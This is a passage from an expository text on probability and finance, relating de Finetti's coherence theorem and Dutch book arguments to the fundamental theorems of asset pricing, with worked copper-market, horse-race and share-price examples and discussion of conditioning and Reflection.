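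The copper market with only cash and A is a counterexample to this last step. It has three states and two assets, so weights exist, as the count implies. One solution, t = 0.7, gives the weights (0.7, −0.2, 0.5). These sum to 1 and reproduce both prices, since 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, but the weight on copper holding its price is negative. The market still has no arbitrage, because the positive weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) reproduce the same prices.

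The Dutch book against a negative betting rate requires the agent to trade a ticket on the state in question. No combination of cash and A pays (0, 1, 0), so this agent has not set a price for a ticket on copper holding, and an opponent has no price to exploit. Once the agent also trades B at 70 cents, he has in effect set one. One unit of A minus two units of B pays (0, 1, 0) and costs 1.20 − 1.40 = −0.20 dollars, so the agent is in effect paying people 20 cents to take a ticket that might win them a dollar. The only solution is now (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), and its negative weight reveals an arbitrage.

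Ruling out arbitrage therefore guarantees at least one non-negative solution, though other solutions may have negative entries. Counting equations can't show that a non-negative solution exists, because the count doesn't depend on the signs of the unknowns. The hyperplane argument accounts for the signs by comparing the payoffs the opponent can reach with the set of sure gains. The theorem Wentworth recommends is still sound, because the gap is only in his shortcut.

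It is less clear that the theorem is the missing link. Avoiding circular preferences gives an agent a ranking of outcomes, but many different utility functions fit the same ranking. For example, utilities of 0, 1 and 100 rank three outcomes in the same order as 0, 1 and 1.5. An even chance of the worst or the best outcome is worth 50 under the first set of utilities, which is more than the middle outcome, but 0.75 under the second, which is less. A ranking alone therefore doesn't determine which weighted sums the agent should compare. The theorem avoids this problem because its assets pay money, which has its own units. Wentworth says that bets and prices can stand for a much wider range of things, but whatever replaces money must also come in amounts that an agent can add and exchange. The theorem does explain why an agent should value payoffs of this kind by a weighted sum.

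### De Finetti's theorem and the asset-pricing theorem

De Finetti's theorem about betting rates is the special case of the theorem about prices in which the assets are cash and a 1-dollar ticket on every event. If the agent is coherent, there are non-negative weights on the states, summing to 1, such that its betting rate on each event is the total weight of the states in which the event happens. The weights are non-negative, so no rate is negative. A certain event happens in every state, so its rate is 1. Two events that cannot both happen share no states, so the rate on "one or the other" is the sum of their separate rates. If the agent's rates violate any of these axioms of probability, no such weights exist and the theorem implies a sure loss, so there is no need to construct a separate Dutch book for each axiom.

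Nau and McCardle go in the other direction, from de Finetti's gambles to the prices of securities. Suppose everyone can borrow and lend at 5 per cent. Someone who borrows 1.20 dollars to buy asset A must repay 1.26 at the end of the year, so the purchase is the gamble (2, 1, 0) minus 1.26 in every state. Applying de Finetti's theorem to this gamble and its reverse gives weights with 2p₁ + p₂ = 1.26. The price of A is then its expected payoff divided by 1.05. Wentworth makes the same adjustment in reply to a reader who thought the theorem implied that any lender who charged interest would create an arbitrage.

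Nau and McCardle treated the finance theorem as de Finetti's in 1991, and Maggis set the two theorems side by side in 2023 and called de Finetti the precursor of modern arbitrage theory. Albanese has built a book on mathematical finance and machine learning around the claim that they are one theorem. He calls them "the same alternative", which can be read as a statement about belief or about prices. In finite dimensions, he uses the same vector to represent a person's probabilities in the first reading and the prices of a dollar paid in each state in the second.

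The usual statement in finance appears to contradict this, because it begins with a probability. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, for example, the model of the market includes a probability measure P from the start. The absence of arbitrage is then essentially equivalent to the existence of another measure, Q, that gives positive probability to the same events as P and under which prices have no expected drift. If the theorem required P, it would hardly explain where probabilities come from.

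Maggis notes that the theorem needs no reference probability when there are finitely many states. Hürlimann starts with one, P, which gives every state a positive probability, and he defines an arbitrage as a trade that never loses and has a positive expected profit under P. But when every state has a positive probability, a trade that never loses has a positive expected profit exactly when it gains in at least one state. In the copper example, the same trades are therefore arbitrages whether the three states have equal probabilities or probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. P only specifies which states are possible.

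Maggis and Albanese differ over what de Finetti prohibited. Albanese uses "coherence" to mean the absence of any combination that never loses and sometimes gains, which makes every weight strictly positive. In Maggis's reconstruction, de Finetti prohibited only combinations that gain in every state, so some weights may be zero. The proofs are nearly the same, and the two theorems are identical as long as both use the same standard.

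Doty is more sceptical, and calls the connection between his own results and the asset-pricing theorem "purely superficial", because the finance theorem assumes a frictionless market with one price for each asset, while he models the individual orders from which people assemble trades. This is reasonable for his results, which concern whether one particular package of orders always wins or always loses. But it is a weak objection to identifying de Finetti's theorem with the pricing theorem, because both concern every package that someone could build from a list of prices. Nau and McCardle's version also allows different buying and selling prices.

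With infinitely many states, the theorems do differ. Maggis imagines an asset that could pay any amount greater than 0 and up to 1, and a bookmaker who prices it at 0. Anyone who takes it for free is certain to gain, but no positive minimum gain is guaranteed. Maggis's definition of a sure loss requires such a minimum, so the bookmaker is coherent. A probability can still reproduce this price, but only one that is merely finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of separate events add up when there are finitely many events but may not when there are infinitely many. An ordinary, countably additive probability cannot reproduce a price of 0, because it gives a positive expected value to any asset that always pays a positive amount.

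## Which probabilities the theorem delivers

If an agent's prices allow no sure loss, at least one probability distribution fits them. Many others may fit too, and some may assign zero probability to a state that could easily occur. How closely the theorem determines the agent's probabilities depends on what counts as exploitation and on how much the agent is willing to trade.

### Sure loss and weak arbitrage

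In the copper market, the agent trades cash at 1 dollar and asset A at 1.20 dollars. Asset A is a mining share that pays 2, 1 or 0 dollars if copper rises, holds or falls, respectively. The weights (t, 1.2 − 2t, t − 0.2) fit these prices for any t from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the agent now prices asset B, the ticket that pays 1 dollar if copper rises, at 60 cents. Then t must be 0.6, so the only weights that fit are (0.6, 0, 0.4). None of them is negative, so the agent is coherent.

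An opponent can still exploit the agent. Half a unit of A costs 60 cents, the same as B. Both pay a dollar if copper rises and nothing if copper falls, but half a unit of A also pays 50 cents if copper holds. The opponent sells B to the agent and uses the money to buy half a unit of A from the agent. He cannot lose, and he gains 50 cents if copper holds. This is a *weak arbitrage*, a combination of accepted trades on which the agent never gains and loses in at least one possible state.

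The same thing happens at the bottom of the range, where B costs 20 cents and the only weights are (0.2, 0.8, 0). The opponent sells A for 1.20 dollars and buys B for 20 cents, which leaves him with a dollar. If copper rises or holds, that dollar and whatever B pays exactly cover what he owes on A. If copper falls, he owes nothing and keeps the dollar.

In both cases the opponent profits in the state with a weight of zero. Ruling out sure losses guarantees weights that are not negative, while ruling out weak arbitrage guarantees a set of weights that are all positive. Conversely, if positive weights fit, every trade has an expected value of zero. Weak arbitrage is then impossible, because a trade on which the opponent never lost and sometimes gained would have a positive expected value.

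We can prove the guarantee by adjusting the hyperplane argument. R is again the set of payoffs the opponent can reach, but we now compare it with the set of payoffs that are nowhere negative and add up to 1 dollar across the states, rather than with the sure gains. Without weak arbitrage, R has no point in this set. The set is closed and bounded, so a hyperplane can strictly separate it from R. The hyperplane's coefficients then give every point in R a weighted sum of zero and every point in the set a positive one. Since (1, 0, 0) is in the set, the first coefficient is positive, and the others are positive for the same reason.

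*The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* points out that Ross's early version of the finance theorem could not guarantee positive weights. Around 1980, Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska proved a version that does, for finitely many states, although Kemeny and the philosopher Abner Shimony had proved much the same result about bets in 1955.

Rationality may not require the stronger standard. An agent that is certain copper won't hold its price sees no harm in giving away 50 cents if it does. De Finetti's weaker standard allows this certainty. The stronger one requires the agent to give every possible state a positive probability, but then someone other than the agent has to decide which states are possible.

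### Which states count as possible

Financial models usually settle this with the reference probability P, which has no other role when there are finitely many states. When there are infinitely many, the choice of P matters more. *Pointwise Arbitrage Pricing Theory in Discrete Time* (2016) credits Paul Samuelson (1965) and Fischer Black and Myron Scholes (1973) with using a reference probability to select scenarios for a share price that moves continuously. Their model gives every contract that depends on the share a single rational price. If the share price could follow any continuous nonnegative path, many pricing rules would be consistent with no arbitrage. Models with a reference probability became standard because they gave definite answers.

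*Asset Pricing in an Imperfect World* (2014) also gives a mathematical reason. In continuous time, the definition of a trader's gains relies on ignoring events of probability zero. Otherwise, there would be too few trading strategies to hedge many contracts.

The pricing probability Q takes only the list of impossible events from P, but that list can contain a lot of information. In the Black–Scholes model, P gives zero probability to all price paths except those that fluctuate to a particular degree, which is the share's volatility. A trader who accepts the list therefore accepts a precise claim about how much the share price will fluctuate.

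Even with infinitely many states, one can avoid such claims by dropping P. *Finance Without Probabilistic Prior Assumptions* (2011) instead requires Q to give positive probability to every open set of states. If the states are possible share prices, for example, every interval of prices must have positive probability, however narrow. Q cannot give positive probability to every single price, because at most countably many prices can have it. The paper proves that a market has no arbitrage if and only if such a Q reproduces its prices.

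### Pricing one more gamble

De Finetti also considered an agent that has already priced some gambles and has to price another. His "fundamental theorem of prevision" states that the agent remains coherent if and only if the new price lies in a closed interval. The top of the interval is the lowest cost of any combination of the priced gambles that always pays at least as much as the new one. The bottom is the highest cost of any combination that never pays more than the new one. Maggis proves a modern version of the theorem.

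Suppose the agent has priced only cash and A. Half a unit of A costs 60 cents and always pays at least as much as B. One unit of A minus a dollar in cash costs 20 cents and pays (1, 0, −1), which is never more than B pays. No other combinations give tighter limits, so the price of B can be anything from 20 to 60 cents.

A price outside the interval leads to a sure loss. If the agent priced B at 10 cents, the opponent would sell A, buy B and have 1.10 dollars left, while owing at most a dollar more than B pays. Inside the interval no sure loss is possible. Suppose the opponent could guarantee himself a gain by selling B and trading the other assets. Then some combination of those assets would cover everything he owed on B and cost less than he received for B. But every such combination costs at least 60 cents, so the price of B would have to be above 60 cents, which is outside the interval.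 A similar argument applies if he buys B.

Maggis adds that the ends of the interval are the lowest and highest expected values of the new gamble among all distributions that fit the existing prices. He does not credit de Finetti with this part. In finance, the upper end is called the superhedging price. A bank that sells B for 60 cents can spend the money on half a unit of A and be sure of meeting its obligation.

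The interval restricts one new price at a time. With only cash and A priced, a ticket on copper holding could cost anything from 0 to 80 cents, and a ticket on copper falling anything from 0 to 40. But the agent cannot choose these two prices independently. If it prices B at 50 cents, the weights become (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), so the ticket on holding must cost 20 cents and the ticket on falling 30.

The interval is never empty, so a coherent agent can always price the next gamble without changing an earlier price. But its existing prices may constrain the new one only loosely. If two agents agree on cash and A, one can price B at 25 cents and the other at 55, and neither is open even to weak arbitrage.

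### When the distribution is unique

Once B has a price of 50 cents, only one distribution fits, because the agent now trades three assets with independent payoffs and there are only three weights to find. Financial economists call a market *complete* if combinations of its assets can reproduce every possible list of payoffs. A market with no arbitrage is complete exactly when only one distribution fits its prices. This result is the second fundamental theorem of asset pricing (*Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, 2026).

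This theorem requires inexploitability, which is a stronger standard than coherence. Suppose the agent trades only cash and A, and prices A at 2 dollars. Only the weights (1, 0, 0) fit that price, even though two assets can't reproduce every payoff in three states. The agent is coherent, but an opponent who sells it A at that price can never lose.

If the weights are all positive and the market is incomplete, other positive weights always give the same prices. At A's usual price of 1.20 dollars, for example, one can add 0.01 to each of the weights on rising and falling and subtract 0.02 from the weight on holding. This doesn't change the implied prices of cash and A, and the weights stay positive if the adjustment is small enough.

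Few agents price enough gambles to make the distribution unique. They would need to price as many independent assets as there are states, and even a few dozen yes-or-no questions produce too many states for that. Trading over time can reduce the number of assets needed. If a share moves to one of only two prices in each period, the share and cash are enough, because a trader can adjust his holdings after every move.

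The Black–Scholes model is complete because it allows continuous trading, but *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* notes that very few continuous-time models are complete. It also warns that such models may give the false impression that traders can replicate every option exactly in reality.

For most agents, the theorem gives a set of probability distributions. The agent's prices don't single out any one of them, so an observer who calls one the agent's opinion is adding an assumption.

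### Separate prices for buying and selling

The set is usually larger if the agent buys and sells at different prices. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed a theory of such agents in 1961, and de Finetti reacted negatively to it. Peter Walley developed the subject at length in a 1991 book.

An agent in the horse race might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket on horse A winning and sell one for 60 cents or more, and do the same with tickets on A losing. Any distribution that gives A a probability of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 fits these trades. At a probability of 0.5, every trade the agent accepts has a positive expected value, so no combination of them can be a sure loss.

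No single distribution explains the agent's refusals, though. If the agent had a single probability for A, refusing to buy the ticket at 45 cents would make sense only if that probability were at most 0.45, and refusing to sell at 55 cents only if it were at least 0.55. The theorem guarantees a distribution under which no trade the agent accepts has an expected loss, but some trades it refuses may have an expected gain under the same distribution. This cannot happen to an agent with a single price for a ticket, because it buys at any lower price and sells at any higher one. Decision theorists say that an agent that will neither buy nor sell has incomplete preferences.

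An agent can also miss a sure gain by refusing bets. Suppose someone offers it a ticket on A winning and a ticket on A losing, at 45 cents each. If the agent judges each ticket separately, it refuses both. Yet the pair would have cost 90 cents and paid a dollar whatever happened. The agent has not lost any money, but it has missed a sure gain of 10 cents. If it had judged the pair as one gamble, it would have accepted, because the pair is worth a dollar under every distribution in its set.

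In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a similar pair of bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. His opponents think that vague evidence calls for a vague opinion. For instance, if a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it's hard to see why you should have an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. You might instead have an interval, say from 10 to 80 per cent.

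Suppose this interval is your probability of rain tomorrow, and you care only about money. You learn that you will be offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses you $10 if it rains and wins you $15 if it doesn't. The second wins you $15 if it rains and loses you $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. If you had an exact probability p, the first bet would have an expected value of 15 − 25p, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The second would have an expected value of 25p − 10, which is positive when p is above 0.4. So anyone with an exact probability takes at least one of the bets. With your interval, it seems natural to say that each bet is optional, so you may refuse both.

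Elga thinks that refusing both is plainly irrational, although he says he has no further argument to offer someone who disagrees. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed because he saw no obligation to choose as if the same distribution applied to both decisions. Betting according to the midpoint of the interval would avoid the problem, but Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having an interval. Someone whose evidence was supposedly too vague for a probability of exactly 45 per cent would have to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45.

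Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga does not establish his conclusion.

Elga later withdrew his criticism of one rule, which tells the agent to judge each option by its lowest expected value over the whole interval. The first bet has a lowest expected value of −5 dollars and the second −7.50, so the agent would refuse either bet if it were offered alone. But an agent that looks ahead takes both. It sees that once it has taken the first bet, it will want the second, because the two together guarantee 5 dollars, and that if it refuses the first, it will refuse the second too and end up with nothing.

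This agent keeps its vague opinion and still collects the sure gain. The sure-loss theorem and the cost of refusing good bets are therefore not enough, even together, to show that everyone needs exact probabilities.

### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, the theorem may deliver a probability that is only finitely additive. The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld have discussed a simple case. The states are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a gamble pays 1/n dollars in state n. An agent prices this gamble at 0, so it will give the gamble away even though the gamble always pays something. The probability that fits this price is only finitely additive.

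As with that asset, the agent loses money in every state, but no minimum loss is guaranteed. In the finite case, the opponent could scale up any sure gain until it was at least a dollar in every state. Here no amount of scaling achieves this, so the agent is coherent. If the opponent takes a million units, for example, he still gains less than a cent when n is above a hundred million.

Some finitely additive probability must therefore fit. One that works gives 0 to each number and 1 to the set of all numbers. For any N, n is then greater than N with probability 1, so the gamble's expected value is at most 1/N. This holds for every N, so the expected value is 0. A countably additive probability can't make the expected value 0, because it has to give at least one number a positive probability.

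De Finetti thought finite additivity was enough. He considered a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules this out, since equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers would sum to zero or infinity. He thought it absurd to call someone incoherent for not favouring some numbers over others. His critics can reply that such a person would give away a ticket on each number, and that an opponent who collected all the tickets would be certain to win. But the opponent would need infinitely many bets, and de Finetti's definition allows only finitely many at once.

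In finance, giving away something that always pays creates an arbitrage unless the definition requires a minimum gain. Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger proved in 1990 that, with finitely many assets and trading dates, ruling out arbitrage relative to P guarantees a countably additive Q even if there are infinitely many states. Continuous trading required a stronger condition. David Kreps ruled out "free lunches", which include gains that traders can approach but never reach. Freddy Delbaen and Walter Schachermayer later used "no free lunch with vanishing risk", which rules out any series of trades that approaches a riskless gain while the largest possible loss shrinks to zero.

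*Two Versions of the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, by Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, gives reasons for accepting finitely additive probabilities in finance too. These sometimes exist when no countably additive probability does, and they give arbitrage-free prices just as well. In some examples, the probability that fits is a mixture of a countably additive one and one that may be only finitely additive, and the weight on the second can be as small as one likes.

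They also list the disadvantages. Such probabilities are almost never unique and do not determine conditional expectations uniquely, which makes it hard to claim that today's price is the expected value of tomorrow's, given what traders know today. The method also works smoothly only if the payoffs are bounded.

Nobody can construct the probability in general. With finitely many states, linear programming computes the weights. With infinitely many, the proof relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem, which generalizes the separating hyperplane theorem. Proving Hahn–Banach requires a weak form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain selections exist without providing any way to make them. The proof cannot avoid Hahn–Banach, because the theorem about sure losses is equivalent to it given the other standard axioms of set theory.

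In de Finetti's lottery, it seems natural to give the even numbers a probability of 1/2 and the multiples of three a probability of 1/3, matching how often they occur. But among the numbers up to N, the proportion whose first digit is 1 keeps moving between about 1/9 and 5/9 as N grows, so frequency doesn't determine a probability for that set. One can choose values for such sets one at a time, but there are uncountably many sets, and no known rule assigns values to all of them.

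This problem is less serious for an agent that only posts prices than it would be for one that had to store the entire distribution. By de Finetti's extension theorem, an agent that only posts prices can price one gamble after another and remain coherent at every step, so it never needs the complete distribution.

### When a small sure gain is possible

So far, we have divided agents' prices into those that fit some probability distribution exactly and those that allow a sure loss. Real agents round their prices and make small mistakes, so nearly all of them are incoherent to some degree. If such small errors made the theorem irrelevant, it would apply to almost no one.

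Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, extends the theorem to agents whose prices allow a small sure loss. The opponent may trade at most one unit of each gamble, since otherwise he could scale up any sure gain without limit. If he can't guarantee himself more than ε, then there is a probability distribution whose expected values differ from the agent's prices by at most ε in total. When ε is zero, this is de Finetti's theorem. Nascimento notes that for finitely many gambles, a general version follows from earlier work by Achiya Dax and V. P. Sreedharan.

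In the copper market with B at 70 cents, for example, if the opponent can trade at most one unit of each asset, his best strategy is to sell one unit of B and buy half a unit of A, which guarantees him 10 cents. The theorem then implies that some distribution gives prices that differ from the agent's by at most 10 cents in total. The weights (0.6, 0, 0.4) are such a distribution. They give the agent's prices for cash and A, and 60 cents for B. The weights from Albanese's procedure do slightly worse, with errors of 4 and 8 cents, or 12 in total.

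One half of the result is easy to prove. Suppose the agent's prices differ from the expected values under some distribution by 10 cents in total. Under that distribution, the opponent's expected gain on each gamble is at most the error in its price, because he trades no more than one unit. His total expected gain is therefore at most 10 cents, so he cannot guarantee himself more than that. The other half says that if he cannot guarantee more than 10 cents, some distribution has expected values that differ from the prices by at most 10 cents in total. Proving this requires a separation argument like the earlier ones.

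The size of ε depends on the units. If every asset's payoffs and price were multiplied by a thousand, the same mistake about copper would look a thousand times larger. The distribution also may not be unique, whether the prices fit it exactly or only approximately.

But the result does explain how slightly incoherent agents can survive among people who would like to exploit them. If trading each unit costs the opponent 7 cents, the arbitrage in the copper market earns him 10 cents but costs him 10.5, so he leaves the agent alone.

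## Bets made over time and the revision of probabilities

So far the agent has posted all its prices at one time. But people change their probabilities when they get news, and the usual rule for revising them starts from a bet that depends on what the news is.

### Conditional bets

A *conditional bet* is one that the two sides call off, with a refund, if some condition fails. Let B be the event that it rains on the day of a race, and A the event that the favourite wins. Suppose an agent pays 50 cents for a 1-dollar ticket on A conditional on B. If it rains, the agent gains 50 cents when the favourite wins and loses 50 cents when it doesn't. If it doesn't rain, the agent gets its 50 cents back. The price at which the agent will either buy or sell this ticket is its conditional betting rate, P(A given B).

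Say the agent also has a rate of 0.5 on B and 0.2 on "A and B". An opponent sells it the conditional ticket for 50 cents, buys a ticket on "A and B" from it for 20 cents, and sells it half a ticket on B for 25 cents. The agent's gains and losses in dollars are:

| Outcome | Buys A given B at 0.50 | Sells "A and B" at 0.20 | Buys half of B at 0.25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, favourite wins | +0.50 | −0.80 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
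| Rain, favourite loses | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Dry | 0 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

To see which rates avoid this, write q for the conditional rate. The conditional ticket gains the buyer 1 − q if it rains and the favourite wins, −q if it rains and the favourite loses, and nothing on a dry day. Someone can get exactly the same amounts by buying one ticket on "A and B" and selling q tickets on B, except that setting up these trades costs P(A and B) − q × P(B). If that cost isn't zero, an opponent can trade one arrangement against the other and keep the difference in every state. A coherent agent's rates must therefore satisfy

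P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B).

In the example, q must be 0.4. At 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 instead of 0.20, and the agent loses the difference. If P(B) is zero, the equation holds for any conditional rate q.

This constraint applies even if nobody offers conditional tickets, because people can build them from ordinary ones. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, the philosophers Easwaran and Stern imagine someone who is 40 per cent confident that a Mars rover will launch and 30 per cent confident that it will land. She sells a $75 ticket on the launch for $30 and buys a $100 ticket on the landing for $30. If the rover never launches, she breaks even. If it launches, she gains $25 if it lands and loses $75 if it doesn't. She has in effect bought a conditional ticket on the landing at a rate of 0.75, which is 0.30 divided by 0.40.

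Swapping A and B in the equation gives P(A and B) = P(B given A) × P(A). Combining the two versions gives Bayes' rule, P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) / P(B). Every term in the rule is a price that the agent posts before anyone knows the weather. If it then rains and the agent quotes 70 cents for a plain ticket on the favourite, the agent has not broken the rule, because its earlier rate of 0.4 was for a conditional ticket and was posted before the rain.

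### Lewis's argument for conditioning

Getting from these prices to a rule for learning requires a further principle. *Conditioning* is the rule that an agent that learns B, and nothing more, should take its old P(A given B) as its new probability of A. The philosopher David Lewis defended this rule with bets placed before and after the agent receives the new information. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalls writing the argument down in 1972 as a course handout. He had thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis, who published his own version in 1999.

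Suppose the agent has corrected its conditional rate to 0.40, so that its present rates are coherent. But it plans to lower its rate on the favourite to 0.30 if it rains, and the opponent knows this. Before the weather is known, the opponent sells the agent the conditional ticket for 40 cents. He also sells the agent a side ticket that pays 10 cents if it rains, for 5 cents, which is a fair price at the agent's rate of 0.5 for rain. If it rains, he buys a plain ticket on the favourite from the agent for 30 cents.

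| Outcome | Buys A given B at 0.40 | Buys side ticket at 0.05 | Sells A at 0.30 after rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, favourite wins | +0.60 | +0.05 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| Rain, favourite loses | −0.40 | +0.05 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Dry | 0 | −0.05 | no trade | −0.05 |

If it rains, the two tickets on the favourite cancel, and the agent loses 10 cents because it bought at 40 cents and sold at 30. The side ticket spreads this loss so that the agent also loses money if it stays dry. Without the side ticket, the agent would lose 10 cents if it rained and nothing otherwise, which is only a weak arbitrage. If the agent planned to raise its rate above 0.40, the opponent would reverse all the trades.

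Skyrms proved in 1987 that an agent that plans to condition is safe from such strategies. If its rate after rain is 0.40, its expected gain under its initial probabilities is zero on any ticket it trades after rain and on the earlier bets. Its total expected gain is therefore zero, which rules out a sure loss, as in Kemeny and Lehman's converse theorem.

News can change a probability without making anything certain. A half-heard weather forecast, for example, might raise the agent's probability of rain from 0.5 to only 0.8. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that in such cases the agent should keep its conditional probabilities and weight them by the new probabilities of rain and no rain. If the favourite's chances are 0.4 in the rain and 0.6 on a dry day, the agent's new probability that the favourite wins is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Armendt constructed a similar betting strategy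 against anyone who uses a different rule for these cases, and Skyrms again proved the converse.

### Plans and changes of mind

Lewis's opponent has to know the plan before it rains. If he expected the agent's rate to fall to 0.30 but it rose to 0.50, he would have to pay 50 cents to buy back a ticket he had sold for 40. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that unless the agent fixes a plan in advance, the opponent has no strategy that guarantees a profit. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* likewise accepts that someone who chooses new rates only after hearing the news is not open to a Dutch book, whatever rates they choose.

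The argument can work even if the agent isn't certain to follow its plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the opponent can sometimes add a side bet that he wins if the agent departs from the plan. But this works only if the agent assigns a definite probability to following the plan, and the argument doesn't require it to. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason not to adopt a rival rule in advance, but not a reason always to condition.

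Christensen objected in 1991 that a guaranteed loss over time can arise without anyone making a mistake. He imagines that he thinks the probability of rain is 25 per cent and his wife thinks it is 50. He agrees to pay a bookie $3 if it rains and receive $1 if it doesn't. She agrees to pay the same bookie $2 if it stays dry and receive $2 if it rains. Each considers their own bet fair, but together they lose $1 whatever the weather. Christensen sees nothing irrational in a couple disagreeing about rain. He therefore thinks that a sure loss arising from a person's earlier and later opinions doesn't show that either opinion is irrational.

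Gillies and the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom replied that the couple would be irrational to keep losing joint funds in this way when they could talk to each other. Easwaran and Stern partly agree. If she buys a picnic for dinner because she expects sun, while he buys a roast because he expects rain, they waste money on a meal they won't eat. They should have agreed on how likely rain was. But if a congressman and a billionaire who runs a political fund want the same party to succeed, and the law bars them from coordinating, their failure to agree on probabilities is not a mistake. On this view, people's opinions should cohere when they share a goal and can coordinate.

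A person's earlier and later selves usually meet both conditions, but not always. Someone who has had a religious conversion may reject his earlier goals, and someone who drank too much last night may not remember what he learned then. Easwaran and Stern therefore reject the claim that conditioning is always required.

Christensen's comparison fits an unexpected change of mind better than it fits Lewis's agent. Before the rain, that agent already knows it will sell for 30 cents a ticket it is now buying for 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore attributes the fault to a tension among the agent's present attitudes. It considers this less serious than violating the probability axioms, because the agent expects to have the rate of 0.30 later but does not have it now.

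### Changes the agent can foresee

If Lewis's method is sound, it also seems to support a much less plausible principle, *Reflection*, which van Fraassen defended with similar bets in 1984. Reflection requires you to trust your future opinions, in the sense that your current probability of A, conditional on your later giving A a probability of r, must be r.

The philosopher William Talbott gave a counterexample. A woman is 99 per cent sure that she had spaghetti last night. She expects to have forgotten this in a year and, because she has spaghetti about one day in ten, to put the probability at 10 per cent then. If she is certain of this, an opponent can sell her a ticket today for 99 cents that pays $1 if she had spaghetti last night, and buy it back for 10 cents next year. She is sure to lose 89 cents, but it would be absurd for her to doubt now what she ate last night.

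The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock replies that the opponent has an unfair advantage because he remembers the first bet and she doesn't. This doesn't help with Christensen's example of a man who has taken a drug that will make him believe in an hour that he can fly, but won't affect his memory. The philosopher Rachael Briggs instead distinguishes inconsistency, which she finds in violations of the axioms and of conditioning, from self-doubt, which she finds in violations of Reflection. The woman and the man are right to doubt their future selves. But Briggs gives no exact definition of inconsistency, so her distinction is hard to apply to new cases.

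Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, concludes that violating Reflection does not expose an agent to a sure loss. In van Fraassen's strategy, the opponent makes his second trade only if the agent's later probability has a particular value. If he misjudges that value, he may fail to trade, and the agent can gain overall. Lewis's strategy against an agent who follows a rule other than conditioning doesn't require the opponent to know the agent's later probability, but Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds.

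In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace this dispute to whether agents who are unsure of their own probabilities can still reliably act on them. For de Finetti, an agent's probabilities are its posted prices, which an opponent can read. Rescorla's distinction is therefore more useful to philosophers who regard probabilities as states of mind.

### Prices over several periods

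As Zollman and Dorst state it, Reflection requires an agent's present probabilities to match its estimates of its future ones. Asset prices obey a similar condition. A price is a *martingale* under a probability distribution if, at every date, it equals the expected next price, given everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a market has finitely many states and trading dates, and traders can base their trades at each date on earlier prices. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* presents Harrison and Pliska's theorem that such a market has no weak arbitrage if and only if some distribution gives every possible state a positive probability and makes every asset's price a martingale. If there is interest, the theorem applies to discounted prices.

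Take again the share that costs 100 dollars today and will be worth 120 or 90 tomorrow. With zero interest, a rise has a probability of 1/3. Now add a second day. From 120 the share moves to 150 or 110, and from 90 it moves to 100 or 80. For each price to equal the expected value of the next, a rise on the second day must have a probability of 1/4 if the share rose on the first day and 1/2 if it fell. Multiplying along each path gives one distribution for the whole period:

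| Tomorrow | Day after | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 150 | 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| 120 | 110 | 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 |
| 90 | 100 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
| 90 | 80 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |

The expected final price is 12.50 + 27.50 + 33.33 + 26.67 = 100 dollars, which is today's price.

The general proof also applies the one-period theorem at each point where traders can act. *The Principle of Coherence* (Shafer and Zheng, 2004) explains why a market without arbitrage at the start has none later, except perhaps in situations of probability zero. If an arbitrage might arise tomorrow, a trader could plan today to wait for it and otherwise do nothing, and that plan would already be an arbitrage. So positive weights exist at every point, and multiplying them along the paths gives the distribution. Conversely, if prices are martingales, every trade has an expected gain of zero when the trader makes it,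 and so does every strategy. This rules out weak arbitrage, as in one period.

The distribution can also be used to price other assets. A ticket that pays 12 dollars if the share reaches 150 is worth 12 × 1/12 = 1 dollar today. Tomorrow it will be worth 3 dollars if the share has risen and nothing if it has fallen. A trader can reproduce it by putting up 1 dollar, borrowing 9 and buying a tenth of a share. If the share rises to 120, he borrows another 24 dollars and buys another fifth of a share. He then owes 33 dollars and owns three tenths of a share, which will be worth 45 or 33 dollars, so he ends with 12 dollars or nothing. If the share falls to 90, he sells his tenth for 9 dollars and repays the loan. If the ticket cost 1.50 dollars, he could sell it, reproduce it for 1 dollar and keep 50 cents.

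### What the theorem implies about learning

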